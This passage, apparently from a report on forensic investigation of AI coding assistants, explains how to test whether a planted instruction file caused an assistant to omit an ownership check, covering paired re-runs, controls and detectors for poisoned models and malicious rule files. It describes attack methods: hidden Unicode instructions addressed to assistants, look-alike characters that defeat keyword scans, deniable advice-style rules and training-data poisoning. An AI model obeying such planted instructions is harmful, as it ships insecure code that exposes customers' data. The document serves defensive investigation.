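Hidden characters like those in the Rules File Backdoor are unusually good evidence because they can show that someone concealed the text. GitHub (2025), which now warns about such characters on its website, advises readers to open the file in an editor that displays them and check whether they are necessary. The check matters because some invisible characters have ordinary uses, for example in emoji. An investigator who decodes the characters and finds sentences addressed to an assistant has much stronger evidence of bad faith than the characters alone provide.

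*Detecting malicious Unicode* (2025), a blog post about protecting the download tool curl, discusses changes that replace a character with one that looks the same. Its author told a reader that GitHub's new warning didn't help with this problem. The curl project wrote its own automatic check, which examines every file in the repository. An attacker could use look-alike letters in an instruction file to defeat a search for suspicious words, but an attacker who writes in plain, visible English doesn't need Unicode tricks.

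### The paired re-run

Finding a suspicious instruction doesn't show that it caused the omission, because the assistant might have left out the check anyway. A paired re-run tests this by repeating the task with and without the instruction:

1. Restore the project to its state just before the assistant wrote the endpoint, including the instruction file as it was then.
2. Set up the same assistant and model in the same versions, with the same personal instructions and stored memories.
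3. Give the assistant the developer's original request and let it finish. Repeat this many times, starting from a fresh copy each time.
4. Remove the suspected text, change nothing else, and run the task the same number of times. Alternate between the two versions so that any change at the model's provider affects both equally.
5. Test each finished endpoint for the ownership check without knowing which version produced it.
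6. Compare the two omission rates.

Repeated runs are necessary because the same inputs can produce different code. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) reports that neither Claude Code nor Codex lets users set the random seed, the number that would make a model's random choices repeatable, so nobody can replay a session exactly. Gruber and Hilgert held constant everything they could control in OpenClaw and still got different behaviour from identical requests.

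The table shows two imaginary results, each from 50 runs with the instruction and 50 without.

| | First result | Second result |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions with the instruction | 40 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
| Omissions without it | 10 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| Difference | 60 points | 6 points |
| Approximate 95% range for the difference | 44 to 76 points | −14 to +26 points |
| Chance of a gap this large if the instruction has no effect | About 2 in a billion | About 69% |
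| Estimated share of omissions due to the instruction | 75% | 12% |

The first result leaves no serious doubt that the instruction makes this assistant omit the check more often, but it doesn't prove that the instruction caused the omission in the original endpoint. The assistant omitted the check in a fifth of the runs without the instruction, so about one in four of the omissions with the instruction would probably have happened anyway.

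The second result does not rule out the instruction as a cause. It is compatible with no effect, but also with a 26-point increase in the omission rate. By the sample-size formula, confirming a true difference of six points would take nearly 1,100 runs per group, so an honest report of 50 runs would state that the cause remains unknown.

### Controls and shortcuts

Removing a passage from an instruction file also gives the model less to read, which can change its work regardless of what the passage advised. A third group of runs can check for this by replacing the suspected passage with harmless guidance of similar length. If replacing the passage reduces omissions as much as removing it does, the advice itself is the likely cause.

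*ReplayRCA* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed AI tasks, uses a different control. It restores a recorded session to one step and checks that the restored session reproduces every recorded observation exactly. It then replaces the assistant's action at that step and lets the assistant continue. As the control, it repeats the original action and lets the assistant continue anew, because a second attempt might succeed without any correction.

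Investigators may also want to know whether the source of the advice mattered. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes a test that keeps the words identical but attributes them to a different source, such as the user or a tool. An investigator could apply this test by moving the advice from the instruction file into the developer's request. If the assistant omitted the check just as often, the file would have no special influence.

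Repeating whole sessions takes a lot of compute, and *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) points out that two runs can diverge for reasons unrelated to the change under test. Its method keeps the earlier steps fixed, changes only what the model sees at one decision, and samples that decision many times. This takes less compute but could underestimate the effect of an instruction file. The assistant reads the file at the start, so the fixed steps may already include a plan to have validation done elsewhere. Removing the file at the last step would not remove that plan.

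*AgentSentry* (2026) applies similar logic while an assistant is still working. It repeats a step under four conditions, pairing either the user's real request or a neutral substitute with either the original suspicious content or a cleaned version. If the assistant proposes an action under both requests, but only with the original content, that content probably caused the action. Because the method compares proposed actions, it would work better for tracing an unexpected upload than a missing security check in an otherwise normal endpoint.

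All these tests depend on adequate records. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) proposes scoring whether a recorded decision meets six conditions for a replay, including a record of the assistant's permissions and a way to recreate its environment. The scoring system does not yet measure whether the environment can be recreated. In a coding investigation, the model may be the hardest thing to recreate, because the provider could have changed or withdrawn it. A re-run on its successor would show how the instruction affects a different model.

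### Tests of models and rules

A paired re-run requires a suspected instruction file to remove, but a weakness that someone planted during training doesn't come from one. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeScan, a scanner built for this case. CodeScan gives a model the beginnings of ordinary programs, adds one candidate word or symbol at a time, and collects the continuations. It then looks for code with the same structure across many continuations and uses another language model to check whether that code has a particular weakness.

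In the main tests, CodeScan recovered the planted weakness from 81 of 84 poisoned models and raised false alarms on 2 of 27 clean ones, or 7.4%. If 1% of models in use were poisoned, a model that CodeScan flagged would have only about a 12% chance of being poisoned.

CodeScan also has trouble with missing checks. The user has to name the type of weakness and supply program beginnings that a clean model would complete securely. Such beginnings may be hard to find for an ownership check that clean models often leave out. The scanner could also find the same insecure structure in a clean model and treat a common mistake as a planted one.

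*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests instruction files instead of models. The tool lists the permissions that a file's instructions would require, such as reading a file, running a program or connecting to a server. It runs a coding task with all of them allowed, then repeats the task with one permission blocked at a time. If the finished code still passes its tests, the task didn't need the blocked permission and the tool flags the file.

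Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious files in the test and 3 of 85 harmless ones, at about $0.22 per file. The researchers used only one coding task and one model, and they stress that an unnecessary permission doesn't prove malicious intent. The method would be little use against an induced omission, because an instruction to leave out an ownership check needs no additional permission that Aletheia could block.

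### Instructions that look like ordinary advice

An attacker can make the instruction deniable too, by phrasing it as engineering advice, as in the files from the Bochum experiment. The question is then whether someone wrote the file, rather than the endpoint, with malicious intent.

The file gives an investigator more to check than the endpoint does. If it says that another component checks ownership, the investigator can look for that component. If the component exists and does the check for other endpoints, the advice was reasonable and the assistant may have misapplied it. If the component never existed, the author needs to explain why they wrote the advice. The investigator can also see whether the author followed the same rule in their own code.

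Whoever wrote a false claim into an instruction may have believed it. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* explains that many instructions describe the code as it was at the time of writing. When the code changes, the description becomes false but is still worded as a command, and assistants keep following it. A rule against repeating ownership checks could have been correct until someone removed the component that performed them. The investigator therefore has to compare the rule with the project as it was when the rule's author wrote it.

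Vague advice is the easiest to defend, but it may not work. The Bochum files had no measurable effect on security, so a re-run of one of them might well look like the second result above. Whoever wrote the file could then deny both the intention and the effect. A specific false claim about which component checks ownership might be more effective and could still sound sincere, but the experiment didn't test one.

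Santos de Moura and colleagues plan to count how often real projects contain guidance that discourages defensive code for non-malicious reasons. This count would help because the base-rate argument applies to files as well as to missing checks. If many honest teams have written similar rules, finding one is only weak evidence that its author meant harm.

### Innocent causes

Several ordinary causes can produce the same endpoint. A re-run can distinguish some of them from an instruction in the project's file, but others produce exactly the same result as a planted instruction.

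| Innocent cause | Likely result of removing the instruction file | What would help to identify the cause |
|---|---|---|
| A vague request that never says invoices are private | The check is still missing | Adding that fact to the request brings the check back |
| A well-meant rule against redundant checks | The check returns | The discussion around the rule and its author's other work |
| An outdated rule | The check returns | An older version of the project in which the rule was correct |
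| A stored preference from an old debugging session | The check is still missing | Clearing the assistant's memory brings the check back |
| A bias from the model's training | The check is still missing | A different model includes the check in the same project |

The second and third rows are the difficult ones because a malicious rule would give the same result. The other rows don't fully rule out malice. Someone with access to the developer's account could have added a stored preference, and a training bias could be deliberate, as some readers of the DeepSeek-R1 study suspected.

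Causes can also combine. A vague request might lead to an omission only when a rule discourages extra checks, so that correcting either one would restore the check. Calling the rule the sole cause would then be misleading. An investigator can test for a combined cause with four groups of runs, one for each combination of the original or clarified request with the original or corrected version of the file containing the rule.

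### Who caused it, who planted it and who is answerable

Attribution involves three separate questions. The first is what caused the omission, and the evidence is strongest for this one. If the records survive, investigators can re-run the task with and without the instruction. This can show that the instruction raises the omission rate and estimate the probability that it caused a particular missing check. It can't establish the cause with certainty, because nobody can repeat the original session exactly.

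The second question is who planted the instruction and whether they meant harm. The change history can identify an account, but someone else may have been using it, and the intruder in the 2003 Linux case falsely named a longtime developer as the author. Investigators would need login records or similar evidence to link the account to a person. Showing intent requires further evidence, such as hidden characters, a false explanation for the change, or server logs showing that the author later opened other customers' invoices. Gruber and Hilgert call this stage of an investigation interpretation because it recovers no new records and depends on how the existing ones fit together.

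The third question is who is responsible for the harm. Technical evidence can show relevant facts, such as who approved the instruction file and whether anyone saw a warning, but the answer also depends on contracts and law. When Karliner reported the Rules File Backdoor, Cursor and GitHub both said users were responsible. Developers could reply that vendors decide how much authority the file has. According to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Claude Code introduces the file with a statement that its instructions override default behaviour and that the model must follow them exactly.

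These questions can have different answers in the same case. An outdated rule that nobody planted may have caused the omission. Or an attacker may have planted an instruction that the assistant ignored, which would make the missing check an accident. The company that ran the invoice site might be accountable to its customers in either case.
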